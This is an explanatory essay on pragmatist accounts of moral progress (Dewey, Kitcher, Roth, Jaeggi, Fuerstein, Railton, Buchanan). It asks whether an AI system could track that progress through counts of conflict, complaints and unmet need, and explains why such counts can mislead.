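# Measuring moral progress as problem-solving: can an AI system use rates of conflict, grievance and unmet need?

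## What does it mean to say that morality exists to solve problems?

The functional view of morality holds that moral rules exist to serve a purpose, such as making it possible for people to live together, and that people can judge the rules by how well they serve it. Someone who takes this view would judge a rule against stealing by whether it works and what other problems it causes. Moral progress then means overcoming the difficulties that people run into when they live together. It doesn't require a perfect society to aim for or a list of eternal moral truths to discover.

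The functional view of morality is attractive partly for practical reasons. Nobody knows how to measure perfect justice, but governments and researchers already count fights, complaints and hungry people, and AI systems can now read enormous numbers of news reports, complaint letters and survey answers. An AI system might therefore be able to tell whether a society is making moral progress by checking whether its problems are shrinking. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what the functional view means. John Dewey and Philip Kitcher are the two most important philosophers on this question.

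### Dewey's starting point

Dewey (1859–1952) was an American philosopher and a leading figure in pragmatism, the school that judges ideas by what happens when people act on them. He thought people act mostly out of habit and start to reflect on how to act when a habit stops working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, a habit can fail because the usual means are missing, because circumstances have changed and the habit now has disturbing results, or because groups with different customs have to deal with each other. People then deliberate, which means they try to identify what is wrong, imagine possible solutions, estimate what each would lead to, and choose one.

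The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream out of habit and notices that it gives her a stomach ache. She imagines what it would be like to give it up, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. She chooses the lactose-free kind because it tastes just as good and the pills are a bother. Her judgment that this is the best option works like a hypothesis, since she can act on it and find out whether she likes the results. Dewey thought moral judgments were open to the same sort of test. People try living by them and see whether they solve the problem with acceptable side effects, and whether another judgment would do better. The main difference is that moral judgments take into account the consequences for everyone, while the woman's choice mostly affects her.

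Dewey used a comparison with medicine to answer the objection that nobody can tell better from worse without some idea of the best. A good doctor uses her knowledge of actual sick and healthy people to find out what ails a particular patient and help him recover. She could not heal people by working from a single picture of perfect health for every patient. A man with a broken leg is better off once he can walk again, and his doctor can know this without any view of perfect health.

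The comparison with medicine is good, but it doesn't remove the need for standards altogether. The doctor still has to know that walking is better than not walking. This rarely causes trouble in medicine, because doctor and patient nearly always agree that a broken leg is bad. People agree much less about which features of their common life are problems.

Dewey also held two views that raise doubts about measuring moral progress by counting problems. The first was that solving a problem tends to produce new ones, because every important want that people satisfy gives rise to another. He made fun of the idea that progress subtracts a fixed amount from a fixed stock of troubles. If he was right, a society could improve for a century and still have as many problems as when it started, though different ones. The second was that each moral situation is unique, with its own defect to put right.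 He did allow that it helps to sort human ills into general classes, because the classes suggest what to look for in a new case. By that reasoning, a count of labour disputes, for example, could direct an investigator to places where something is wrong, but it could not replace the investigation.

### Kitcher's history of moral rules

Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University who takes much of his approach from Dewey, added an account of how morality might have begun. His book *The Ethical Project* (2011) presents it at length, and *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) gives a shorter version.

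Kitcher's account starts with chimpanzees and bonobos, which live in groups of mixed age and sex, as he argues early human ancestors did. Living this way takes what he calls psychological altruism: an animal changes its wishes, feelings and intentions to fit those it perceives in another, without expecting to benefit later. But an animal may respond only to its allies, or stop responding when tempting food turns up. Kitcher calls it an altruism failure when one group member doesn't adjust to another's plain wishes or needs. These failures lead to fights, and the group then has to spend a great deal of time on grooming and mutual reassurance to restore peace. As a result, apes can live together, but not smoothly or in very large groups.

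On Kitcher's account, human beings dealt with this problem by inventing rules. At first this took only the ability to hold back from doing what had caused trouble before, mostly out of fear of what others would do. The most successful groups later added other motives, such as awe of ancestors and gods or pride in acting together, until people had something like a conscience. Kitcher thinks the first rules were simple requirements to share scarce resources and not to start violence. He calls the whole practice a "social technology" whose original function was to remedy altruism failures.

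Morality, like other technologies, acquired new functions as it developed. Kitcher compares it to transport. People first wanted to travel more quickly and easily, but once they had cars and aircraft, they also needed roads, landing strips, signals, driver training and insurance. He suggests that rules for sharing created new needs in a similar way. Once people were expected to share, they wanted more to share, which encouraged division of labour and then trade with neighbouring bands. Trade required some protection for outsiders, and specialised work required qualities like industry and courage. Eventually people wanted far more from life than food and safety, and morality acquired the further function of expanding what a human life could include.

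The new function can interfere with the old one. When a society helps its most talented members to flourish, it tends to become less equal, and the wishes of the rest may go unanswered. Kitcher calls this functional conflict. Progress means serving the functions better when they don't conflict, but when they do, a gain in one comes with a loss in another. Kitcher rejects both a strict rule, on which a change is progressive only if no function suffers, and a lax one, on which any gain is enough whatever the losses. On his view, people have to deliberate about which combination of gains and losses to prefer, so his theory contains no formula for adding them up to compute progress.

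Kitcher openly says he does not know how much of this prehistory happened. He offers many of the steps as "how possibly" explanations, meant to show that morality could have arisen without divine revelation or a special faculty for perceiving moral facts. He is more confident about the broad outline, in which limited altruism made group life difficult and rules helped. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), who argue that ethics began earlier and solved other problems first, quote him as calling his dates "speculative". A reader can doubt the story and still think it worth finding out whether moral rules reduce the troubles people have now. But if the story is wrong, it is harder to defend choosing altruism failures as the troubles that count.

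### Progress from a problem and progress towards an ideal

The transport comparison also illustrates Kitcher's main claim about progress. Transport improves when journeys that were slow, dangerous or impossible become faster, safer or possible. Inventors have not been approaching an ideal transport system, because there isn't one. Kitcher calls this kind of improvement "progress from", in contrast to "progress to". The term for it in this report is pragmatic progress.

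One of his moral examples is an early form of the law of retaliation, under which a man who killed the child of another man of standing was punished by the death of his own child. Later versions punished the killer instead. The change looks like an improvement, and one can see that without a theory of the ideal penal code, or even without thinking that the later law was very good.

Progress towards a goal takes two main forms: a society can come to resemble an ideal one, or people can approach moral truth by replacing false moral beliefs with true ones. Kitcher criticises the second idea more, and his favourite example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker who became a tireless opponent of slavery. When Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman, he did it but felt uneasy. If he had discovered a moral truth, it should be possible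 to say how. Röntgen discovered X-rays because he saw a screen fluoresce, but Kitcher finds nothing comparable in Woolman's journal. Thousands of Woolman's contemporaries did the same sort of thing every day without being troubled, and he became sure that slavery was wrong only after long discussion with other people. Kitcher thinks Woolman reopened a conversation about how people should live together, which eventually led many to recognise that ignoring the wishes of enslaved people was an altruism failure.

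Kitcher allows talk of moral truth but reverses the usual order by defining truth in terms of progress. On his account, a moral statement is true if it corresponds to a rule that people would go on keeping however much further progress they made.

Kitcher has kept to this position since. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Julia Hermann writes that he rejects what he calls the "Discovery View", on which moral progress consists in finding truths that hold independently of anyone's mind. He holds instead that people make moral progress by changing their moral practices to overcome the problems they face. In *Deus Ex Machina*, O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues reject his attempt to get moral guidance from prehistory, but agree that ethical progress is better understood as improving an existing state than as approaching a fixed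 endpoint.

### What there is to count

Progress away from a problem looks measurable in a way that progress towards an ideal does not. Measuring how far a society is from an ideal requires specifying the ideal, and philosophers have disagreed about what it is for over two thousand years. To find out whether a problem has eased, one only needs to measure it at two different times. Problems also leave evidence, which an unreached ideal does not. Feuds lead to deaths and court cases, and hunger lowers children's weight.

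Three kinds of trace look promising, and each has some basis in Kitcher's account. The first is conflict, meaning an open clash between people or groups, from two neighbours in court over a fence to protests and organised violence. In his account, the earliest groups experienced their problem as tension and fighting long before anyone could have said what caused it.

The second is complaints. A grievance is a wrong that a person or group feels and blames on others or on institutions, whether or not they say anything about it. When they voice it, it becomes a complaint that others can record. A tenant who resents her landlord because her flat is cold has a grievance, and she makes a complaint when she writes to the city's housing office. Complaints are important in Kitcher's later work, and the method he proposes in *Moral progress* (2021) includes procedures for listening to them.

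The third candidate is unmet need. A person has an unmet need if she lacks something that she requires, by some stated standard, to avoid serious harm or to take part in social life. For example, a child has an unmet need if she goes to school without breakfast because there is no food in the house. In Kitcher's account, people who adopted the first moral rules, about sharing and violence, in effect endorsed everyone's desire for food, water, shelter and safety, so unmet need may be the candidate closest to what he thinks morality was originally for.

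Each of these could at most supply an indicator of moral progress, a computable quantity that stands for something we cannot observe directly. Examples of indicators are the number of violent deaths per 100,000 people in a year and the share of households that skipped meals last month for lack of money. Doctors use a thermometer reading as an indicator of the course of an infection they cannot see, and they can tell from it that a fever has come down without anyone having defined perfect health.

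But the fever may have come down because the patient took an aspirin, while the infection continues. The temperature reading is then accurate but misleading about the disease. An accurate measurement can therefore lack construct validity, which is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is meant to stand for. If a city closes its housing office, an accurate count of complaints to that office will fall to zero even though tenants' homes are still cold.

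The moral case has a further gap, because Kitcher's progress is a change in moral practices (the rules people live by and how well those rules work), whereas the three indicators measure living conditions. Those conditions can change for reasons other than the rules. Violent deaths might fall because the population has grown older, and hunger might rise after a bad harvest in a society that had just improved its rules for sharing.

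An AI system that reports falling conflict, fewer complaints and less unmet need therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether it can compute those quantities properly from existing records. The second is whether, if it can, they would track moral progress.

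## When do pragmatists count a moral problem as solved?

Complaints about cold flats may fall because landlords repaired the heating or because they evicted the tenants who complained. Anyone who measures moral progress by the decline in problems therefore has to distinguish a solved problem from an unsolved one that no longer appears in the records. Four accounts in or near Dewey's tradition suggest how to do this, and they require rather different evidence.

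### Making a trouble stop and resolving it

The philosopher Amanda Roth draws the most direct distinction between overcoming a trouble and resolving a problem in *Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving* (*Journal of Political Philosophy*, 2012). People overcome a trouble if they get it to stop by any means, but they resolve the problem only if they also give every relevant value its due.

She needs the distinction to answer the "modest proposal" objection. The name recalls Jonathan Swift's satire about ending Irish poverty by selling the babies of the poor as food. Suppose a society considers teenage pregnancy a problem, and its government ends it by forcibly sterilising teenagers. If moral progress just means getting rid of problems, this would be moral progress, and a theory that implies that must be wrong.

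Roth replies first that a solution must not create worse problems than the one it removes, and forced sterilisation plainly would. His second reply is that a solution must respect the values that made the situation a problem. People disagree about why teenage pregnancy is a problem, but suppose it is one because it can cut short a girl's education and leave her with less control over her life. A government that sterilises her by force takes away far more of that control than a pregnancy would.

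An AI system could partly apply the first reply by counting more than births to teenagers. If it also tracked medical injuries, lawsuits and the number of adults who want children and cannot have them, the sterilising government would soon look very bad, though someone would still have to decide how many injuries outweigh how many births. Adding more counts does not help with the second reply, because applying it requires somebody to say why the situation was a problem, and birth records don't contain that reason.

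A remedy can also remove a symptom without removing its cause. Roth's example is anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells that makes people tired. Enough coffee may relieve the tiredness without curing the anaemia. She also applies the distinction to women's work. If many women in a country are miserable because custom keeps them at home, and their doctors prescribe tranquillisers, a survey the next year may well find less misery even though the custom has not changed. An investigator who had only the surveys from before and after the prescriptions would report an improvement.

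Roth's hardest case is Tim Zaal, a former neo-Nazi who was troubled by an emotion that didn't fit his beliefs and eventually gave up the beliefs. This looks like moral progress in one person, but Roth admits that suppressing the emotion might also have counted as a resolution. The problem was a clash between what he felt and what he believed, and getting rid of either would have ended it.

This is a large admission, since most people think Zaal made progress because of what his old beliefs meant for the people he hated. If he had merely learned to stop feeling uncomfortable, that would not have helped them. Roth can say that their interests are among the relevant values, so a Zaal who only lost his discomfort would not have given every value its due. But the neo-Nazi Zaal would have denied that their interests were relevant. The distinction between overcoming and resolving works well once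 people agree on which values are relevant, but it doesn't tell them how to agree.

To call a problem resolved by Roth's standard, an investigator would have to observe much more than a falling number. With the cold flats, she would want to see that they are warmer and that the same tenants still live in them. She would want to know whether landlords fixed the boilers or handed out blankets, and whether the repairs pushed rents so high that families now go without food. She would also need to know what the tenants minded about the cold. If part of their grievance was that landlords treated them with contempt, warming the flats may not resolve the problem.

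### Hearing complaints

Kitcher argues that the people affected have to work out together which values count. In *Moral Progress* (2021) he proposes a procedure for this, drawn from three historical cases: the abolition of slavery in the New World, the widening of opportunities for women since the late eighteenth century, and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. In each case, society went a very long time without listening to the people who suffered. William James, one of the founders of pragmatism, had hoped that "the cries of the wounded" would save moral philosophers from error. In *Naturalising Kant* (2022), Kitcher calls this too optimistic, because others often fail to hear the cries and sometimes the wounded don't cry at all.

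Kitcher (2022), in *A method for moral progress*, distinguishes two kinds of problem. A problem of exclusion exists when people complain and others ignore them, as when enslaved people petitioned for their freedom and got no answer. A problem of false consciousness exists when the oppressed have adopted their society's judgments and do not protest. A woman faced this problem if she never thought of becoming a doctor because everyone she knew considered medicine unsuitable for women.

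In the procedure for voiced complaints, people first rank the complaints by urgency, then ask whether they are warranted, and finally look for a remedy. Ranking is necessary because people can't investigate every complaint, just as courts can't hear every case. Kitcher would start with the complaints whose remedy would bring the most relief if the complaints proved justified.

All three stages depend on discussions that meet three conditions. The participants represent every perspective found among the people affected. They rely on well-supported information, and nobody may insist on a premise whose support is in dispute. They also try to see the problem from one another's perspectives and look for an outcome that everyone can tolerate. Kitcher calls such a discussion an ideal conversation, and he treats the ideal as a tool for diagnosing what is wrong with actual discussions.

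The book states the details as eleven principles, which Kellogg (2022) reproduces in a review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*. A situation enters the procedure as problematic at first sight if even one person resents that the accepted moral framework permits it. A slaveholder who resented a society's decision to let enslaved people go free would meet this condition as easily as the people he had enslaved, so a count of complaints at this stage would include his along with theirs.

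Kitcher considers a group justified in its choice of complaints to investigate if an ideal conversation would endorse each one as urgent and the participants don't unanimously rank any omitted complaint above a chosen one. Suppose a city has time for one inquiry and faces three urgent complaints, about cold flats, police searches and noise from bars. If everyone ranks cold flats above noise, the city may not investigate the noise and leave out the flats. But if half the participants put the flats first and half put the searches first, it may choose either. The rule therefore excludes some choices without producing a single ranked list. An AI system that gave every complaint an urgency score would settle disagreements that Kitcher leaves to the participants.

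At the second stage the participants decide whether a complaint is warranted. The slaveholder's complaint presumably fails this test. The people he enslaved take part in the conversation, he may not appeal to unsupported claims about their inferiority, and he has to try seriously to see the matter as they do. Kitcher bets that a demand to own people would not survive these conditions. That is plausible, but it's easier to accept for a dispute that ended long ago than for one in which decent people still disagree.

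At the third stage, a proposal resolves a problem if an ideal conversation would endorse the move from the old situation to the new one. The conversation has to represent the people with a stake in either situation. If repairing the flats would raise rents, it has to include people who might later be unable to afford the flats, even though they have never complained about the heating. This gives Kitcher's account some protection against remedies that move a problem from one group to another.

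According to the ninth principle, a change in moral practice is progressive if people would retain it through an indefinitely long series of justified resolutions. One successful remedy does not yet amount to progress. *Moral Progress*, as quoted in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), puts the idea more simply by saying that progress "happens when justification sticks." An investigator could check whether a reform has lasted fifty years, but never whether it would last indefinitely, so any report of success has to be provisional.

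On Kitcher's account, a reform's success depends on whether people who deliberated under his three conditions would have kept it, so checking whether it lasted isn't quite the right test either. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 ruling that the constitution protected a right to abortion. Anyone can observe that the earlier ruling did not last in law, but both sides in the abortion dispute can claim that such deliberation would have favored their position. A bad rule can also last for centuries because nobody lets its victims speak.

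Nobody can observe what an ideal conversation would have concluded, so the best evidence comes from actual discussions that resemble one. In an interview published by Justice Everywhere, Kitcher said that French president Emmanuel Macron had made a good start on deliberating about global warming with his Citizens' Convention on Climate, and that such groups should meet all over the world and then talk to each other. He also wants the conversation to represent future generations, whose views somebody will have to imagine. In *Naturalising Kant*, Kitcher describes the evidence that such deliberation works as scant but somewhat encouraging, since it has succeeded in a few places on a small number of issues.

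False consciousness requires a different approach because there may be no complaint to start from. The problem arises when a society's moral practice reserves some ideals of the self (roughly, conceptions of what sort of person to be and what matters most in one's life) for certain groups, and at least some of the people excluded accept the restriction even though they could benefit from adopting those ideals. In the extreme case, everyone accepts it. Under Kitcher's tenth principle, societies should therefore review such restrictions periodically, even when nobody has challenged them. He also suggests social experiments with willing participants. For example, if people fear that disaster will follow when women enter a profession, the most direct test is to admit the women who want to join.

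*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* raises a serious difficulty for this part of the account. If only the procedure makes a change progressive, and the procedure starts from complaints, then a society with no complaints has no problem for the procedure to solve. The fact that women accepted their restrictions in an unfair society doesn't alone show that they were mistaken, because people can form a belief under unfair conditions and still keep it after a fair discussion. On this argument, Kitcher must either give up the duty to look for unvoiced problems or admit that he is relying on a standard from outside the procedure.

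He does seem to rely on one. Under the tenth principle, as Kellogg reproduces it, the urgency of a review depends on an estimate of how much suffering and confinement the restrictions would cause if they proved unwarranted. This assumes that suffering and confinement are bad before anyone has complained of them. Most people would accept this modest assumption, but it means that an investigator who follows Kitcher must look at how people live as well as at what they say.

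To report success on a problem of exclusion, an investigator would have to observe that the people who complained got a hearing, that the discussion roughly met the three conditions and found their complaint warranted, and that the people affected accepted the remedy and continued to accept it. For false consciousness, she would look for evidence that people now have real access to lives that custom used to close to them, and that those who try such lives value them. Complaints may well rise while the problem is being solved.

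By this standard, a fall in conflict would be only indirect evidence that a moral problem has been solved. A government that bans protests can reduce open clashes while leaving people as unresponsive to each other's wishes as before.

### Learning from failure

Kitcher's procedure deals with complaints one by one. Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher at Humboldt University in Berlin, is more interested in whether a society has become better at dealing with problems in general. She works in critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that began with the Frankfurt School, and draws a good deal on Dewey and Hegel. In *Progress and Regression*, published in English in 2025, she argues that progress lies in how a society changes.

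When a drought causes famine in an agrarian society, the shortage of food is a first-order problem. Suppose that droughts come regularly but the society never builds storehouses, because something about its institutions or beliefs keeps it from responding sensibly to a known danger. Jaeggi calls this a second-order problem, because it concerns a society's means of solving first-order problems. She thinks that social progress and regression both take place at this second level. A society progresses when it overcomes such obstacles and learns how to learn, and regresses when something systematically blocks its learning.

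Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, quotes Jaeggi's description of progress as "a certain way of responding to crises and solving problems". On this view, a good outcome alone does not count as progress. Jaeggi says that if she woke up able to fly, it would be strange to say she had made progress at flying, since she would have learned nothing. By the same reasoning, a society whose hunger ends because the rains return has not made progress, since it has not learned how to prevent hunger.

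On Jaeggi's account, therefore, accurate statistics can fail to show whether there has been moral progress. Imagine two districts that each had 1,000 hungry households during a drought and 100 a year later. In the first district it rained, while in the second people held a public inquiry, found that local merchants had hoarded grain, built a common storehouse and changed the rules for running it. The number of hungry households fell equally in both, but Jaeggi would find progress only in the second. The figures might not differ until the next drought, when hunger would return to the first district but perhaps not to the second.

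An investigator who followed Jaeggi would therefore care less about whether problems are declining this year than about what happens from one crisis to the next. She would check whether people found out why the old arrangements failed, whether critics could speak without punishment, and whether institutions changed as a result. Some of this leaves records that an AI system could read. For example, if official reports on three successive floods all recommend the same repair to the same dam, that is fair evidence that something blocked learning after the first two.

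But repeated failure is easier to detect than learning. A ministry may reorganise itself after every disaster without understanding any more than it did before. Jaeggi also denies that the enrichment she has in mind is quantitative. She says it isn't like steadily filling a glass, because the glass itself changes in the process. A society that learns from a crisis may come to see a different problem from the one it set out to solve. The second district, for example, began by looking for food and ended by changing who controlled the grain. A single statistic tracked over the whole period would not show that change.

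Not everyone accepts that this kind of learning is the right thing to look for. Sauer argues that better problem-solving is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral progress. Klement (2025), in *Functional Learning as an Ideology of Modern Society*, finds that Jaeggi's idea of learning is too formal to guide people until they specify it further.

### Being satisfied on reflection

Jaeggi's account also leaves open whether people in the two districts are content with the arrangements they end up with. In *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* (2019), Michael Fuerstein, a philosopher at St. Olaf College, interprets Dewey as holding that a change succeeds when the community itself is satisfied, on reflection, with the practical results. Fuerstein contrasts Dewey with present-day "epistemic democrats", who defend democracy partly because they think it tends to reach correct decisions. They usually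 assume that a decision can be correct independently of what the voters think.

Fuerstein explains the contrast with an example from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in which a community tries to reduce muggings on a bridge. Nearly everyone wants fewer muggings, so the community only has to find out how to reduce them, and a count of muggings will show fairly well whether it has succeeded. But political questions are often harder because people disagree about what the problem is. In disputes over abortion or religious rights, for instance, citizens' own judgments help determine what counts as a problem and what would be a good solution. Fuerstein's point is about democracy, but it also suggests that raw counts will be most useful where people already agree on what the problem is.

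A community that has long been dissatisfied with a norm or practice tests a change much as the woman in the earlier example tested lactose-free ice cream. But many more people have to live with the result, and they may react to it in very different ways.

Satisfaction here has to rest on information, argument and thought, and to survive reflection, so feeling pleased isn't enough. It also isn't a single quantity like happiness. Fuerstein says that Dewey criticised utilitarians for grouping all human aims under happiness, when liberty, fairness, community and creativity are different forms of flourishing that people respond to in different ways. If Dewey was right, a survey that asks people to rate their lives from zero to ten measures only a small part of what his standard requires.

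A solution that satisfies people in one period may also fail them in the next. Dewey's example was freedom. In the late eighteenth century, people who had lived under overbearing monarchs understood freedom as being left alone. During the nineteenth century, mass production and the free market left many people less restricted by kings than by the need to survive in a market. Redistribution of wealth then became a new hypothesis about how to make people free. The older idea had solved a real problem, but not the later one. An index of freedom that counted only government interference would have missed much of what went wrong later.

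Fuerstein's modern example is same-sex marriage in the United States. According to the Pew figures he gives, support rose from 31% in 2004 to 61% in 2019, while opposition fell from 60% to 31%. Gay Americans began making their dissatisfaction public in the 1960s. This led to discussion, then to some legal protection and more visibility in politics and culture, and then to more sympathy and further reform. Fuerstein points out that the rational arguments for equality had stayed the same since at least the 1960s. He attributes the growing support to people's experience of living in a society where gay people had more rights.

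The figures fit this story, and they come closer to Dewey's standard than a count of protests would, because they record what people think of a practice. But they can't confirm the story alone. Some of the shift may have come from younger people replacing older ones, without anyone reflecting on the practice. The polls also don't show whether approval rests on good information or on a wish to agree with the neighbours. And they covered the general public, whereas the original dissatisfaction belonged mainly to gay people, a small minority in any national sample. A large majority could be satisfied with an arrangement that leaves the people who complained no better off.

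So the evidence that a problem has been solved would have to include the judgments of both the people whose dissatisfaction started the inquiry and the people who had feared the change, after they had all lived with it for a while. An investigator could interview the same people before and after a reform, give them accurate information about its effects, let them hear from each other, and see whether their approval held up. She would need to repeat this, since people may like a reform at first and regret it later. She would also have to find out whether they were satisfied because life had improved or because they had stopped hoping for anything better.

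### How raw counts compare with the four accounts

Records of conflict, complaints and unmet need provide some of the evidence needed to apply each account. Opinion polls, which measure approval, provide a little more.

| Account | The problem is solved when | What raw counts capture | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth: resolution | The trouble and its cause are gone, and every relevant value has had its due | Whether the trouble has become rarer, and whether other recorded troubles have grown | Whether the cause remains, why the situation was a problem, and whether the remedy respected those reasons |
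| Kitcher: ideal conversation | The people affected would accept the remedy after an inclusive, informed and sympathetic discussion, and would go on accepting it | Which complaints people voice, how often, and whether they return after a reform | Whether the complaints are warranted, whether everyone affected had a hearing, and restrictions that nobody protests |
| Jaeggi: learning | The society has overcome whatever kept it from learning from its failures | Whether the same kind of crisis returns, and how much damage it does | Whether an improvement came from learning or luck, and whether people could handle a new kind of crisis |
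| Dewey, in Fuerstein's reconstruction: reflective satisfaction | People who live with the change are satisfied with it on informed reflection | How many people approve, and whether open signs of dissatisfaction have declined | Whether approval rests on good information, experience and attention to others |

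## Does less conflict mean moral progress?

Open conflict is a natural first thing to count, since Kitcher traces morality back to fights in early human groups. In *Self-Conceptions and Evolution*, Wallimann-Helmer reads him as holding that ethics has served throughout human history to reduce social conflict and the risk of instability. On that reading, a country with fewer riots and political killings than ten years ago has probably improved its morality, and anyone with a good archive of news reports could check.

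Another argument for counting conflict doesn't depend on prehistory. People whose interests a society neglects tend to cause conflict, so conflict is evidence of neglect.

### How neglected interests produce unrest

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the best-known version of this argument. He starts by defining an arrangement as morally right to the degree that people would approve of it if they counted the interests of everyone affected equally and had full and vivid information. He calls this rationality from a social point of view, or social rationality. He means objective interests, which may differ from what a person wants now.

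Suppose a society gives very little weight to the interests of its tenant farmers. Railton argues that it has a potential for unrest, much as a person who ignores some of her own needs is liable to become dissatisfied. If the farmers can organise, they press landowners and officials to consider their interests, and the rules may change in their favour. His historical examples are the rebellions against feudal estates and later movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. The process doesn't require democracy. Railton cites research on villages in colonial Mexico as evidence that unrest won concessions even in very hierarchical societies.

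Railton imagines a society that discounts the interests of some members, although every member thinks it just. He expects alienation, low morale and a decline in the authority of officials well before opinions about justice change. An AI system that looked only for riots would miss these early signs.

The argument assumes that members of the neglected group want what is in their interest, though their upbringing or narrow experience may prevent that. It requires that they not be too scattered or weak to act together, and that the authorities be unable or unwilling to crush them. Railton also seems to assume that the powerful will sometimes find it easier to give way than to put up with the trouble.

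He admits that these conditions often fail. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He predicts only an uneven long-run trend towards including groups "capable of some degree of mobilization", and he thinks that in other circumstances one could expect the opposite. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), is more hopeful. He argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement. He lists social movements among its causes, but these too require people who are able to form them.

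Unrest is difficult to use as an indicator of moral progress because it depends on a group's ability to mobilise as well as on how neglected the group is. A rough model is that unrest equals neglect multiplied by ability to mobilise, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A badly neglected group (0.8) that can hardly organise (0.1) then produces unrest of 0.08. Ten years later, the society has reduced its neglect of the group to 0.6 and legalised the group's newspapers and associations, which raises its ability to mobilise to 0.3. Unrest is now 0.18, more than twice what it was, although both changes were improvements. Someone who has only the unrest figures cannot tell how much of the change came from neglect and how much from the ability to mobilise.

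The timing of unrest can also mislead. Railton, drawing on historians such as Barrington Moore and E. P. Thompson, observes that long-suffering groups often act only when someone threatens a customary entitlement. Peasants who have put up with serfdom for generations may revolt when their lord fences off a common pasture. A chart of revolts would show a sudden moral failure in the year the pasture was fenced, but none during the generations of serfdom before it.

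Still, Railton's account suggests that a conflict count should work best where nearly everyone can harm nearly everyone else and nearly everyone gains from restraint. He thinks norms against aggression, theft and promise-breaking come closest to social rationality because they meet these conditions. He expects slower and less stable improvement where one side has far more power to harm the other, as in slavery, caste and the subordination of women. So a fall in violent quarrels between neighbours is decent evidence that their rules for living together have improved, but an absence of open conflict between masters and slaves is evidence of little more than the masters' power.

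### Did injustice help to end slavery?

In *The arc of the moral universe*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997) applies a similar argument to slavery itself. The title comes from a saying Martin Luther King made famous, that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. Cohen defends the more limited claim that slavery's injustice contributed to its demise.

Cohen begins with the fundamental interests of enslaved people in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Slavery was unjust because it conflicted so sharply with these interests that enslaved people could not have accepted it in a free and informed agreement. The same conflict led them to resist, which made slavery less durable. Cohen then argues that calling slavery unjust adds something to the explanation beyond the fact that it frustrated these interests. One reason is that many people who fought slavery did so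 because they thought it unjust.

This argument works only if enslaved people had some power, but they didn't need enough to overthrow their masters. They could work slowly, break tools, run away or join the other side in a war, all of which made slavery more costly to maintain. During the American Civil War, nearly 180,000 Black men, many of them formerly enslaved, served in the Union army. The argument is much stronger if the masters also had a rival who could take advantage of the resistance.

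Philosophers disagree about whether injustice can explain anything. *Moral Explanations* uses a sentence about slavery as an example of a moral explanation of a historical event. Leiter (2009), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, objects that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanations of what happens. Someone looking for an indicator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because if frustrated interests lead to resistance, resistance is some evidence of them, whether or not injustice is a further cause.

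The history gives only moderate support to this link. According to IBW21's historical essay *American Slavery and the Relentless Unforeseen*, slave revolts and plots did not appreciably slow the growth of the plantation system, which began in the sixteenth century and eventually stretched from Brazil to British North America. This is compatible with Cohen's claim, since a cause can contribute to an outcome without working quickly or alone. But for roughly two centuries, a terrible injustice produced recurring resistance and very little correction. A low rate of slave rebellion in a colony in 1740 would mostly have reflected how well armed the planters were.

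### Quiet without a remedy

In *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012), Allen Buchanan identifies a related problem in Kitcher's theory, although he was not writing about measurement. He argues that Kitcher describes the original function of morality in two ways. In some passages, the function is to remedy altruism failures that cause serious social harm, such as fighting. In others, it is to remedy altruism failures whether or not they cause such harm. These functions differ because a ruler could prevent the harm without remedying the failures, for example by frightening people into silence.

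Kitcher says that a repressive elite treats only the symptoms of altruism failure, and he refuses to count its rule as moral progress or even as part of what he calls the ethical project. Buchanan thinks this verdict makes sense only if the function of ethics is to remedy the failures themselves. If people invented rules to reduce fighting, and the elite's rules reduce fighting, those rules seem to have served their purpose.

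Counting conflicts can make repression look better than reform. In a hypothetical valley of 10,000 people, 60 belong to a religious minority that the rest bar from the only hospital. One year the minority holds 12 protests. If the valley's council threatens to expel any family that protests again, there may be no protests the next year. If the council instead opens the hospital to everyone, members of the majority may be angry enough to hold 30 protests. An AI system that gave the council a better score for fewer protests would rate the threat above opening the hospital. And if the 60 had been too frightened to protest in the first place, opening the hospital could not have improved the score, because there were no protests to reduce.

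In the valley, the council can use a count of protests to judge how well it is avoiding the costs of an altruism failure, but not whether the failure is still there.

Buchanan traces Kitcher's shift between the two functions to an assumption about the earliest human groups. Kitcher thinks that every adult in them had roughly equal power, because the group needed everyone's cooperation and each person could threaten to withhold it. This gave each adult something like a veto. The group could stop the trouble only by responding to everyone's wishes, so avoiding the harmful effects of the failures required remedying them. Once some people could dominate others, as Kitcher agrees has been happening for thousands of years, the dominant could avoid those effects without remedying the failures. Buchanan adds that the world's richest people have become very good at insulating themselves from the harms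 of inequality without reducing it.

Buchanan thinks this leaves Kitcher with a dilemma. If morality exists to avoid social conflict, Kitcher can explain how it grew out of a non-moral dislike of fighting, but not why it should protect people who can't make trouble. If it exists to respond to everyone's wishes for their own sake, he has assumed a moral commitment from the start without explaining it.

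Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, replies in the same issue of the journal that Buchanan has read too much into the notion of an altruism failure. Altruism varies in strength, in the people it extends to and in the situations that prompt it, and a failure is any lack of responsiveness in these respects. Calling something a failure doesn't commit anyone in advance to giving everyone's wishes equal weight. Kitcher compares limited altruism to a parasitic infection and social tension to the pain it causes. Because the infection causes so much pain in so many situations, people have to treat the cause. He says it was a fact about how the earliest groups lived that they could do this only by attending to all their members.

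The reply helps the theory a fair amount by explaining how people could have started by disliking fights and ended up working on their unresponsiveness to each other, without assuming equality at the outset. It does much less to support a conflict count, because it makes conflict a symptom of that unresponsiveness. In a band of eighty people who all depended on each other, conflict closely tracked unresponsiveness, so counting fights would have been a reasonable way to check on the band's morality. In the valley, the majority can get along very well without the 60, so its unresponsiveness to them may not lead to conflict.

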